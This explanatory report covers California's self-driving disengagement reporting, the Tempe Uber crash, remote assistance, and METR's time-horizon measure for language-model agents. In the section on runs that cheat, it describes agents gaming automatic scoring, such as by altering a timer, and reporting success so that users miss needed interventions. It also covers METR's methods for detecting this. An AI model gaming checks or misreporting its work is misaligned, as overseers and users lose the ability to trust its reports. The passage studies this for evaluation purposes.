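An SAE level shows who is supposed to take over from a self-driving car, but not how often anyone does. For more than a decade from 2014, California required companies testing self-driving cars on its public roads to report to its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the miles their cars drove and their "disengagements," meaning certain switches from automated to manual driving. Dividing the miles by the disengagements gives a version of the mean time between interventions, measured in distance. Claims Journal (2020) described the figures as the only standardized measure of the technology available to the US public, though by then the companies were questioning their value.

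### What counted as a disengagement

The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement in a car with a test driver as a switch out of autonomous mode, either because the technology had detected a failure or because safe operation required the driver to take over immediately. In a driverless car, it was a deactivation required for the safety of the car, its occupants or the public. For each disengagement, companies had to describe the cause in plain language, give the type of road, and state who had initiated the switch.

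Taking the wheel to park at the end of a shift therefore didn't count as a disengagement, but braking for a child the car hadn't noticed did. Many takeovers were harder to classify. If a driver steered around a double-parked truck because the car seemed slow to react, nobody could be sure whether the car would have managed alone.

Google's first report, for September 2014 to November 2015, shows how much judgment went into reporting disengagements. Its cars drove 424,331 miles and had 341 disengagements, or one every 1,244 miles. In 272 of them, the technology had detected a failure. The other 69 were takeovers that Google considered necessary for safety. Google replayed events in a simulator without the driver's intervention and found that the car would have hit something in 13 of the 69.

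The reports also left out a lot of driving. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) lists the exclusions, which include driving in simulation, on private roads, in other states and with systems below Level 3. Companies didn't have to report disengagements during driving under a deployment permit, which they need to charge passengers for driverless rides.

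### How the reports became a league table

Google's project, which became the company Waymo, went from 5,600 miles per disengagement to 11,000 in 2018, according to Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019). Automotive Fleet ranked Waymo best and Apple worst that year. For the year to November 2020, Crowe (2021), in *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing*, put Waymo first with 29,944.69 miles per disengagement and Cruise second with 28,520.34. Reporting these figures to a hundredth of a mile, or about 50 feet, overstates their precision.

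The DMV warned in February 2026 that the reports were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies." Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* compared them anyway. Its figures for the year to November 2025 are:

| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
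| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

Nuro's cars averaged 646 miles between disengagements, which doesn't show that they could not go 700 miles without human intervention, as the campaign group claimed in its headline. If the disengagements came at a constant rate, about a third of the stretches between them would have been longer than 700 miles.

Zoox's lead depends on only 20 events, so its long-run average could plausibly be anywhere from about 39,000 to 99,000 miles between events. Even the low end is twice Waymo's figure, so the gap is probably not due to luck. But Zoox may have counted different kinds of events or driven on different roads.

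### Why the number misled

The first problem was that companies classified events differently, which is why Robohub calls disengagements a messy statistic. Suppose two companies each test their cars for 100,000 miles, and each company's drivers take over 50 times in identical situations. One company reports all 50 takeovers and scores 2,000 miles per disengagement. The other decides afterwards that safety required only five of them and scores 20,000. Both could have followed the rule in good faith. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for its driverless testing rules includes a commenter's request to make the reports more specific and consistent.

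Driving on easy roads also raised the miles per disengagement. A car that disengages once every 500 miles downtown and once every 20,000 miles on the highway averages 976 miles per disengagement if it splits its miles equally between the two. If it drives 90% of its miles on the highway, the average rises to 4,082 with no change to the software. Nuro's figure fell from 2,044 miles in 2024 to 646 in 2025, and it's unclear from the totals alone whether its cars got worse or its testing got harder.

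Cautious test drivers lowered the number of miles per disengagement, much as distrustful users made Olsen and Goodrich's robots seem less autonomous. A company that told its drivers to take over at the first sign of trouble would probably have fewer crashes but a worse score than one that told them to wait.

Driverless cars had nobody on board to disengage them. A driverless car that is unsure what to do can stop and ask for help while staying in autonomous mode. The legal definition of a disengagement covered driverless cars only when safety required someone to deactivate the technology. This left a large gap by the final report. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reports that 4.2 million of the 9 million test miles in that report were driverless. Waymo also drove 61.5 million miles under its deployment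 permit between 2023 and September 2025, all exempt from disengagement reporting.

These problems show up in Waymo's own figures, which fell from an average of nearly 30,000 miles per disengagement in 2020 to about 19,000 in 2025. The average fell even as the company removed the drivers from much of its fleet, probably because the driving its cars did best had moved into commercial service, leaving harder roads and newer software in the test figures.

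The reports were still of some use. A company that kept its rules and routes the same could learn from its own trend, and outsiders could see from the descriptions of causes which kinds of situations gave the cars trouble. When California proposed a standard form for the reports, Consumer Watchdog called them critical to understanding the state of the technology.

### Uber's target before the Tempe crash

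Uber used a similar measure internally. In March 2018, it was struggling to meet a target of 13 miles per intervention in Arizona, according to company documents described in the New York Times report *Uber's Self-Driving Cars Were Struggling Before Arizona Crash* (Wakabayashi, 2018). Waymo was then reporting 5,600 miles per intervention in California, though the two companies may not have counted the same events.

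That month, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe at night. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but it kept changing its classification of her and failed to predict that she would cross its path. Its software did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The test driver had been looking at her phone. She was alone in the car because Uber had cut its crews from two people to one a few months earlier.

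The NTSB blamed the crash on the driver's distraction and on Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers. It didn't mention the 13-mile target in its statement of probable cause.

The crash nevertheless shows that such a target ignores how serious an intervention is and whether the driver is paying attention. The driver took hold of the steering wheel a fraction of a second before the impact, which counts as one intervention, the same as steering around a double-parked truck. A driver who is looking at a phone also intervenes less often, which improves the score.

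A better score can also make the driver's job harder. At an average of 25 mph, a car that needs help every 13 miles needs it about every half hour. If it needs help only every 5,600 miles, the driver would wait 224 hours between takeovers, or more than five weeks of full-time work, and few people could stay alert for that long.

### Advice and remote driving

When a car has no driver, people in an office can still help it. California's 2026 rules use SAE International's definitions of two kinds of remote help. A remote driver does some or all of the driving, such as by steering and braking over a video link. A remote assistant gives the car information or advice, and the car continues to drive itself. If a delivery van is blocking the lane, the car might send a query about whether it can go around. The assistant looks at the camera images and answers or suggests a path, and the car plans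 how to follow the advice without hitting anything.

The distinction between remote driving and remote advice matters most when the connection is slow. A car moving at 25 mph travels 2.8 meters in a quarter of a second, so a remote driver with that much delay always brakes late. A stopped car waiting for advice can easily tolerate the same delay. SFMTA (2025), San Francisco's transport agency, also points out that a test driver behind the wheel can see the road directly, while a remote driver sits at a console elsewhere.

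Wrong advice from a remote assistant can still be dangerous. If the assistant tells a car that a school bus has finished unloading when it hasn't, the car could drive past children crossing the road. A company that says its staff never drive the cars remotely has therefore only partly explained how much the cars depend on people.

Cruise was unusually direct about remote help in November 2023, when its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, wrote in an online discussion that its cars received remote assistance 2 to 4% of the time. CNBC's *Cruise confirms robotaxis rely on human assistance every four to five miles* (Kolodny, 2023) also reported that the company had about one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars.

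In 2020, Cruise reported more than 28,000 miles per disengagement, over 6,000 times the distance between its cars' requests for help in 2023. The years and the driving were different, but both figures could be true even of the same trips, because a car that asks for help every four miles has no disengagements if a person never needs to take the wheel.

The fan-out formula developed for mobile robots also provides a check on Cruise's figures. If a car needs an assistant 2 to 4% of the time, one assistant could in theory handle 25 to 50 cars. Cruise had one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars, which left a margin for times when several needed help at once. It would need that margin most when a power cut or parade affected many cars.

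Waymo has disclosed its remote-assistance staffing but not how often its cars request help. In a February 2026 letter to US Senator Ed Markey, the company said it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars. The assistants worked in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, and Waymo said they advised the cars but did not drive them.

That is one assistant for about 43 cars. If every car was on the road and each assistant helped one car at a time, the cars were getting help at most 2.3% of the time. With only 2,000 cars on the road, the limit would be 3.5%. The true share could be far lower, because the assistants may spend most of their shifts waiting. The staffing figure therefore can't show whether Waymo's cars needed less help than Cruise's.

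According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for the 2026 rules, the robotics researcher Missy Cummings submitted comments criticizing Waymo for stationing "remote drivers" in the Philippines and warning of communication delays. Waymo says these workers are assistants, which would make delays less serious. Cummings wanted both remote drivers and remote assistants to be in the contiguous United States, partly so that authorities could hold them accountable. That argument applies equally whether staff drive badly or give bad advice.

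### What replaced the reports

The DMV had originally planned to collect more data on disengagements. A 2024 draft would have required monthly reports instead of annual ones, a change SFMTA (2024) welcomed. A bill in the California Legislature would have extended the reporting requirement to cars in commercial service. According to SFCTA's *San Francisco County Transportation Authority Feedback on Proposed Regulations* (2025), the bill was vetoed because of concerns about the timeline.

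By December 2025 the California DMV had changed course and proposed dropping the disengagement reports in its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*. Its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the final rules on April 28, 2026.

When testing with a driver, companies must now report each time the driver takes over because of a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure." The California State Assembly briefing defines this as a malfunction in the automation or another part of the vehicle that prevents the system from reliably doing its share of the driving on a sustained basis. The definition includes cases where the system still works but performs worse.

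For driverless cars, companies report "immobilizations" instead. An immobilization occurs when a car stops in an active traffic lane, can't continue, and needs someone to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely. Companies must report how many minutes the car was stopped and whether it was blocking emergency vehicles or standing on rail tracks. They also report crashes, miles driven and, during testing, hard braking on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 mph.

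The department wrote in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that it no longer considered disengagements "the most meaningful metric of automated driving system safety performance." It accepted the industry's argument that many disengagements were routine or precautionary and had little to do with safety, and it wrote that the old reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights."

The department also described the old rule as requiring companies to report any deactivation of autonomous mode, even a routine one, but the rule's text covered only detected failures and takeovers needed for safety. If companies were reporting routine takeovers as well, the department could have clarified the rule instead of abolishing it.

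San Francisco's agencies had wanted to keep the old data. In June 2025, SFCTA, which plans the city's transport, asked for disengagement rates to be included in the minimum measures for both testing and commercial service. It also wanted mileage broken down by area, type of road and time of day, which would have helped account for cars being driven on easy roads. SFMTA asked the department to keep publishing the reports so that independent researchers could look for trends.

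SFMTA did not necessarily oppose the replacement when it was proposed, but in its December letter, SFMTA (2025) called the new term "entirely subjective" and perhaps worse than the old one. Kodiak, a self-driving truck company, also told the department that the definition was vague and might bring disengagement reporting back under another name. Waymo wanted to limit the definition to failures that would probably have ended the trip immediately, and Nuro wanted to leave out planned disengagements. The department rejected these changes, partly because they would have excluded events relevant to safety.

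In the Tempe crash, for example, nothing in Uber's software had broken, but the software made no allowance for a pedestrian crossing there. If an alert driver had braked in time, the old rule would clearly have required a report, because safety required the takeover. Under the new rule, a company could argue that there had been no malfunction. The department could reply that the car's performance was degraded, but the company decides first what to report.

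Outsiders may also find it harder to check those decisions. The department refused requests to commit to publishing the raw reports, because they could contain trade secrets or personal data, which it has a duty to protect. The old reports, by contrast, had been public for a decade, so researchers could at least see how inconsistent they were.

The new measures don't count remote assistance either. A car that stops, gets advice and drives on isn't immobilized under the Assembly briefing's definition. SFMTA noted that a car could wait 10, 20 or 30 minutes for a remote assistant without its company considering it unable to continue. Companies applying for driverless permits must describe what triggers a request for remote help, the expected response time and the communication delays. The department's account of these requirements includes nothing about how often cars request help.

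Under the new rules, remote drivers need individual permits but remote assistants don't, and neither group has to be in the United States. Inside Global Tech points out that separate state rules for robotaxi services remain in force. Those rules require companies to report stoppages, and the DMV says the reports are meant to show how reliable the service is for passengers.

### How many miles it takes to count deaths

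Neither disengagements nor their replacement measures how often self-driving cars kill people. In *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research organization RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how much driving it would take to measure this directly. People in the United States died in road crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. Self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate was no higher.

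The calculation is the rule of three with miles in place of hours:

miles = −ln(0.05)/(1.09/100,000,000) = 2.996 × 100,000,000/1.09 ≈ 275 million

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover the required distance. One death along the way, which could easily happen even if the cars were as safe as human drivers, would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, instead of only setting an upper limit, would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

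California's 9 million test miles are far fewer. Even if nobody had died in them, they could show only that the death rate was below 33 per 100 million miles, about 30 times the human rate. On the same assumption, Waymo's 61.5 million commercial miles could show only that it was below 4.9, more than four times the human rate. These limits are high because so few miles were driven, and they aren't evidence that the cars are that dangerous.

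Less severe harm takes fewer miles to measure. Kalra and Paddock put injuries from reported crashes at 77 per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would show that the cars were no worse than human drivers. That is far more than the 50,000 miles that California's new rules require for ordinary cars at each stage of testing. SFCTA points out that a fleet of 100 cars driving 25 miles a day would finish a stage in 20 days. It asked for at least a million miles, which would reveal more problems but still be too few to draw conclusions about deaths.

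The calculation assumes that the cars and roads stay the same, but companies change their software every few weeks. An update that fixes one problem may introduce another, so it's unclear how many of the miles driven with the old version should count toward the new one. The human average also includes drunk drivers and rural highways, which makes it a poor benchmark for a taxi that drives only in a city. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't establish safety by test driving alone.

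Interventions are much more common than deaths, so they can show sooner whether a self-driving system is improving. In 2025, Nuro's cars had a disengagement every 646 miles, so its engineers could probably tell within weeks whether a software change had helped. But calculating a death rate from disengagements would require knowing what fraction of them would have killed someone without the driver, and that fraction isn't constant. In October 2021, the automation in a Pony.ai test car shut itself down because of a rounding error, and the car hit a road sign within 2.5 seconds. A shutdown on an empty road might have been harmless, but it would also have counted as one disengagement.

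Intervention and crash rates can move in opposite directions. Suppose a company's drivers start taking over twice as early, so that interventions double and crashes halve. A regulator looking only at interventions would think that testing had become more dangerous, while one looking only at crashes might not notice that the software was no better and that the improvement would disappear without the drivers. When Kodiak suggested relying mainly on crash reports, the DMV answered that crashes reveal problems only after the harm is done. California now collects crash reports separately from reports of system failures and immobilizations. It needs both, because a car can go for months without human help and still do serious harm the first time it makes a mistake.

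## Task length as a measure of language-model agents, 2025 to 2026

Miles between interventions can serve as a measure for self-driving cars because they all do roughly the same job. A language-model agent might rename a file in one run and look for a bug in an unfamiliar program in the next, so the length of its runs depends largely on what people ask it to do. METR's time horizon is therefore a task length, measured by how long the task takes a person. METR warns that it is not how long an agent can act autonomously.

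Readers easily confuse an agent's time horizon with how long it can run unattended. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that MIT Technology Review attributes frequent misreadings of METR's chart to the complexity of its measures. The time horizon is still somewhat relevant to unattended running, because there is little point in leaving an agent alone all day with a task it will almost certainly fail.

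### From timed experts to one number

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). To measure it, researchers first choose tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that have clear instructions and a program that scores the result. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) analyzes 228 such tasks, which range from looking up a fact online to projects that take a person up to 30 hours.

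METR pays skilled people to attempt each task and times them. Each task typically gets about four attempts, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. A very slow attempt raises the geometric mean less than it would raise an ordinary average. For times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable times and relied on an expert's estimate.

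The agent then gets the same instructions, and generally the same tools, as the people did. METR runs it six times on each task, with a limit on how long it can work and how much text it can process. Finally, METR fits a curve to the successes and failures:

p(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−b(log₂ H − log₂ t)))

p(t) is the agent's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, H is the agent's 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the exponent is zero, so the chance is one half.

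OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, or 137 minutes. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives its 80% time horizon as 25 minutes. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, so

b × log₂(137/25) = ln 4, and b = 0.565

Each doubling of task length cuts GPT-5's odds of success by 43%. Extrapolating the same curve gives a 95% time horizon of less than four minutes. A time horizon, like a neglect time, is hard to interpret without its threshold.

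METR doesn't report a 99% time horizon, which would require many more tasks, most of them very short. The result would also be sensitive to mistakes in the tasks. If a mistake made one task in 50 impossible to pass, no agent could reach 99% overall.

The 50% success rate at a model's time horizon is an average across tasks, and the model may succeed every time on some and fail every time on others. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same tendency across 26 models. In 83% of model-task pairs, every run had the same result. The figure would be about 60% if the runs were independent and METR's curve gave the correct probability of success for each task.

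How much an unattended agent gains by retrying depends on how its successes are spread across tasks. If an agent with a 50% success rate has an even chance on every task, three independent attempts will succeed at least once 87.5% of the time. If it always succeeds on a third of the tasks, always fails on another third and has an even chance on the rest, three attempts will succeed at least once on only 62.5% of the tasks. Running longer doesn't help with the tasks it always fails.

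### Do agents have a half-life?

In 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that agents fail more often at longer tasks because they have a constant hazard rate for each minute that the task would take a human. An agent would then have a half-life, so if it completed half of all two-hour tasks, it would complete a quarter of four-hour tasks and an eighth of six-hour tasks. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, reports that Ord found this a good fit to METR's original data.

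The model uses the same formula as the neglect curve of a robot that drives until it meets a tree. If the chance of success is exp(−ht), the 80% time horizon is

H × ln(1/0.8)/ln 2 = 0.32 × H

which for GPT-5 is 44 minutes, not 25. The two models differ even more at other success rates:

| Chance of success | Task length on METR's curve | Task length with a constant hazard rate |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 29 seconds | 2 minutes |
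| 95% | 3.7 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes | 44 minutes |
| 50% | 137 minutes | 137 minutes |
| 20% | 12.5 hours | 5.3 hours |

One model is weak evidence, but other analyses point the same way. Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

The constant s sets the time scale. If κ is 1, the hazard rate is constant, and if κ is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found κ values between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading AI models and about 0.37 for humans. GPT-5's two time horizons imply a κ of 0.67. In 2026 Ord dropped the assumption of a constant rate and concluded that agents' hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on."

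Zhao objects that the curve can't show this either, because it compares different tasks instead of following an agent through one task. Suppose half of an agent's tasks have a half-life of 30 minutes and the other half have a half-life of 10 hours. The agent would complete 59% of one-hour tasks, 47% of two-hour tasks and 41% of three-hour tasks. Someone who read these figures as the progress of a typical run would conclude that the agent had a 59% chance of getting through the first hour, a 79% chance of getting through the second and an 89% chance of getting through the third. The agent's hazard rate is constant within each task, but it seems to become steadier as it works because the longer tasks it completes are nearly all from the easier half.

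Zhao proves that when a model's 80% time horizon is less than a quarter of its 50% time horizon, METR's curve is compatible with a hazard rate that falls, stays constant or rises during a task. GPT-5's 80% horizon is 18% of its 50% horizon, so its curve can't show which of these patterns is correct.

Repeated runs can help test whether the hazard rate is constant. If it is, the chance of completing a one-hour task twice in two runs equals the chance of completing a two-hour task once, because both involve two hours of risk. This holds even if some tasks are harder than others, as long as difficulty is unrelated to length. By the same reasoning, the time horizon for four successes out of four should be a quarter of the ordinary one. Merlet Echavarría (2026) calculated it from METR's data and found it was shorter by a factor of only 2.3 to 2.4. In Zhao's model, this implies that the hazard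 rate rises during a task, the opposite of Ord's revised view.

But this conclusion also assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a complete one-hour task. Zhao tested this assumption on artificial tasks whose steps a program could check one by one. In four experiments with two openly available models, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the early steps that the short and long versions shared. Much of the effect came from the longer lists the models had to work with. If METR's tasks behave similarly, agents do worse on long tasks partly because those tasks are harder from the start, not only because there is more time for something to go wrong.

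If the hazard rate falls during a task, it makes sense for a supervisor to check on the agent early and then leave it alone, but if the rate rises, the later stages need the most attention. METR's data come from the results at the end of runs, so a supervisor can't use them to choose between these approaches.

*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compares METR's curve with exponential decay on a collection of mathematical programming problems. The two curves rank the models in nearly the same order and give time horizons of a similar size. The choice of curve matters more at high success rates. Zhao cites work by Moss (2026) that allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. The 80% time horizon then differs by about a factor of ten depending on whether it describes a typical task or the average over all tasks.

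### Faster growth and a scale that ran out

METR's original data, released in March 2025, showed that the time horizons of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks. It added 73 tasks. It also removed 15 and updated 53, often because they were confusing, had scoring errors or were easy to cheat on. The number of tasks that would take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31.

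METR also re-estimated 14 models. The table gives some of the results in minutes, with confidence intervals in brackets:

| Model | Original tasks | January 2026 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 [2.5–10.3] | 3.5 [1.6–6.9] |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 [28–94] | 60 [32–106] |
| o3 | 94 [48–165] | 121 [74–201] |
| GPT-5 | 138 [68–281] | 214 [117–480] |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 [110–1,268] | 320 [170–729] |

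Older models mostly scored lower on the new tasks and newer ones scored higher, so growth in task length looked faster. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for the period since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for the period since 2024. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR calculated it with the old estimates for the earliest models.

Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of period. A time horizon that doubles every 196 days grows 3.6-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 89 days grows 17-fold. Part of the apparent speedup also came from the choice of tasks. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties, and says the episode showed how important it is to define which tasks it wants to measure performance on.

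By then, the tasks were becoming too short to measure what the models could do. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the original tasks took human contractors eight hours or less. METR had measured how long humans took on only five of the 31 longest tasks in the new set.

Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had an estimated 50% time horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, had predicted in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and by March considered that far too conservative. But Cotra, who works at METR, didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower end equals the central estimate for Opus 4.5, so the interval is consistent with almost no progress, while the upper end is more than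 eight working days.

The interval for Opus 4.6 was so wide because METR needs some tasks that a model can do and others that it can't. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left little evidence of where its ability ended.

On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on the model's capabilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved before. It still sometimes misread subtle instructions, and it chose poor measures of success in an open-ended research project. METR judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research and development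 projects lasting several weeks.

METR then relied more on other evidence. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) used Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic staff member, plus a few of its own tests. By November, METR (2026) considered Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 at tasks with easily checked results. It based this judgment mainly on the model's performance in a contest to speed up the training of a small language model, and on information from Anthropic. These methods can show that a model has improved, but they do not measure its task length in hours.

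### Whose hours?

METR bases its time horizons on how long tasks take skilled people who have an average of about five years of relevant experience but have never seen the project before. It therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who knows the project might need only 30 minutes. An agent with a two-hour time horizon may be able to take over only half an hour of an experienced colleague's work, and with only a 50% chance of success.

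METR's treatment of failed attempts could have the opposite effect. If one tester finishes a task in two hours and two others each give up after four, METR's method gives a human time of two hours, because it averages only the successes. Assuming people finish at a constant rate, a better estimate is ten hours, the total time worked divided by the one success. Judging a warehouse robot only by the runs that ended in a rescue is the same mistake, because it leaves out the hours from all the other runs.

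*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reanalyzed METR's data to see how much the uncertainty in human completion times matters. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the models' time horizons by 28% to 47%. Allowing for the uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a time horizon of 12 hours could be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

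The growth rate varied much less, with the doubling time changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If METR's estimates of human task times were all double the true values, each model's time horizon would also be double its true value, but the doubling time would be the same.

Errors that grow with task length are harder to rule out. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had used stronger people for the harder tasks. If METR had timed five-minute tasks with typical engineers and ten-hour tasks with engineers who were twice as fast, typical engineers would have needed 20 hours for the longest tasks. Measured growth from five minutes to ten hours, about 6.9 doublings, would then really be about 7.9 doublings in the same period, so the true doubling time would be about 13% shorter.

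### Ten times longer is not always ten times harder

Even if the human times were perfectly accurate, a given increase in the time horizon might not represent the same amount of progress everywhere on METR's chart. METR's formula assumes that each doubling in human time makes a task harder for an AI model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and estimated the relationship between human time and difficulty from the data.

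The analysis covers 228 tasks and 26 models. It uses item-response theory, a family of methods, used for exams, that estimate both the difficulty of a question and the ability of a student from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In the main version of the analysis, each task has its own difficulty, which depends partly on how long the task takes a human and partly on which group of similar tasks it belongs to.

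Tasks that take a person two minutes were almost as hard for the models as tasks that take 30 minutes. Outside this range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling of task length. Increasing a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

To check their curves, Nguyen and Fithian fitted them to results on some groups of tasks and predicted the results on others. Their predictions were more accurate than those from METR's method on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement was for models with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for these models fell outside METR's 95% confidence intervals.

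This problem is more serious for the history of the trend than for recent models, which are well above the flat range. Nguyen and Fithian also don't dispute that the trend is exponential. When they plotted their own ability scores instead of time horizons and rescaled them, the chart nearly matched METR's. METR may therefore have measured general ability at software tasks well, even where its conversion into minutes was inaccurate.

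The conversion could go wrong again as tasks get longer. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep rising steadily with task length beyond the current 30-hour limit. If 40-hour tasks were about as hard as 200-hour tasks, a small improvement in a model could add weeks to its time horizon.

In some fields, the time a task takes humans hardly predicts how difficult it is for AI models. METR found only a weak relationship for questions about videos, and Mertens and colleagues (2026) found the same for a broad range of economically useful tasks. METR reports similar exponential growth in several fields but very different time horizons, and expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all useful work. A 12-hour time horizon is therefore incomplete without its field, much as a car's Level 3 rating is incomplete without its operational design domain.

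### Tidy tasks and runs that cheat

METR's tasks are also less messy than most jobs. METR rated them on 16 kinds of messiness, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the average score as 3.2 out of 16, with no task above 8. The tasks have automatic scoring and a clearly defined scope, and need little outside context. By contrast, an employee asked to improve a company's billing software might first have to find out which department had complained, what the complaint was, and whether other departments wanted the software left unchanged.

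METR's 2025 paper found that agents did worse on messier tasks. In later research, their performance fell substantially when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. Code can pass every test and still be hard to read or maintain, for example.

Self-contained tasks make it easier to compare people and agents fairly, because both can get the same instructions and scoring. If a human tester could phone a colleague and the agent couldn't, a difference in their results would be hard to interpret. But removing such differences also makes the tasks less like jobs in which knowing whom to ask is part of the skill.

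Agents can also cheat when scoring is automatic. If the task is to make a program run faster, an agent might alter the timer. METR looks for cheating with language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several people then review the suspicious runs and decide whether to change their scores. The whole evaluation typically takes one to two weeks.

A few undetected cases of cheating can matter when there are so few long tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds in 30 of 60 runs on ten tasks of 16 hours each, and six of the successes turn out to be cheating. Its success rate at 16 hours falls from 50% to 40%. If the rest of the curve has the same slope as GPT-5's, its 50% time horizon falls from 16 hours to less than 10.

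Cheating during an unattended run is also worrying apart from its effect on measurement. The agent finishes and reports success, so its user might never know that they needed to intervene.

### The November 2026 update

On November 20, 2026, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title includes the claim that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

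The doubling time in the March 2025 data was seven months, but Newsroom America writes that the original chart showed a doubling every four months. Four months is closer to the 131 days that METR calculated for the period since 2023 using its January 2026 tasks.

The models did less well when the work required judgment. In one task, METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, were nevertheless "borderline above the bar," up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

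A time horizon is hard to calculate for work like this. METR's formula requires each run to be scored as a success or a failure, but experts may disagree about whether an evaluation is good. Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind the update, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the weaker results.

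The gap may come partly from how companies train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and gets a reward when it succeeds, which is easiest to arrange when a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress clearly accelerated on several measures after reasoning models arrived in 2024, but warns that it may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to check. Most of METR's original tasks are the easily checked kind that benefited.

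### Benchmarks against work inside companies

Two days before METR's update, OpenAI reported that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses such data from OpenAI and Google to argue that extrapolations from METR's chart are badly misleading. Naam estimated that the best model on September 1 had an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours by METR's standard, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

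The comparison is indirect because Naam's 26.7 hours was converted from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rather than measured by METR. It is also well above 16 hours, the point beyond which METR considered its own 50% time horizons unreliable. Some of the factor of 133 could therefore come from the conversion, as critics of the article suggested.

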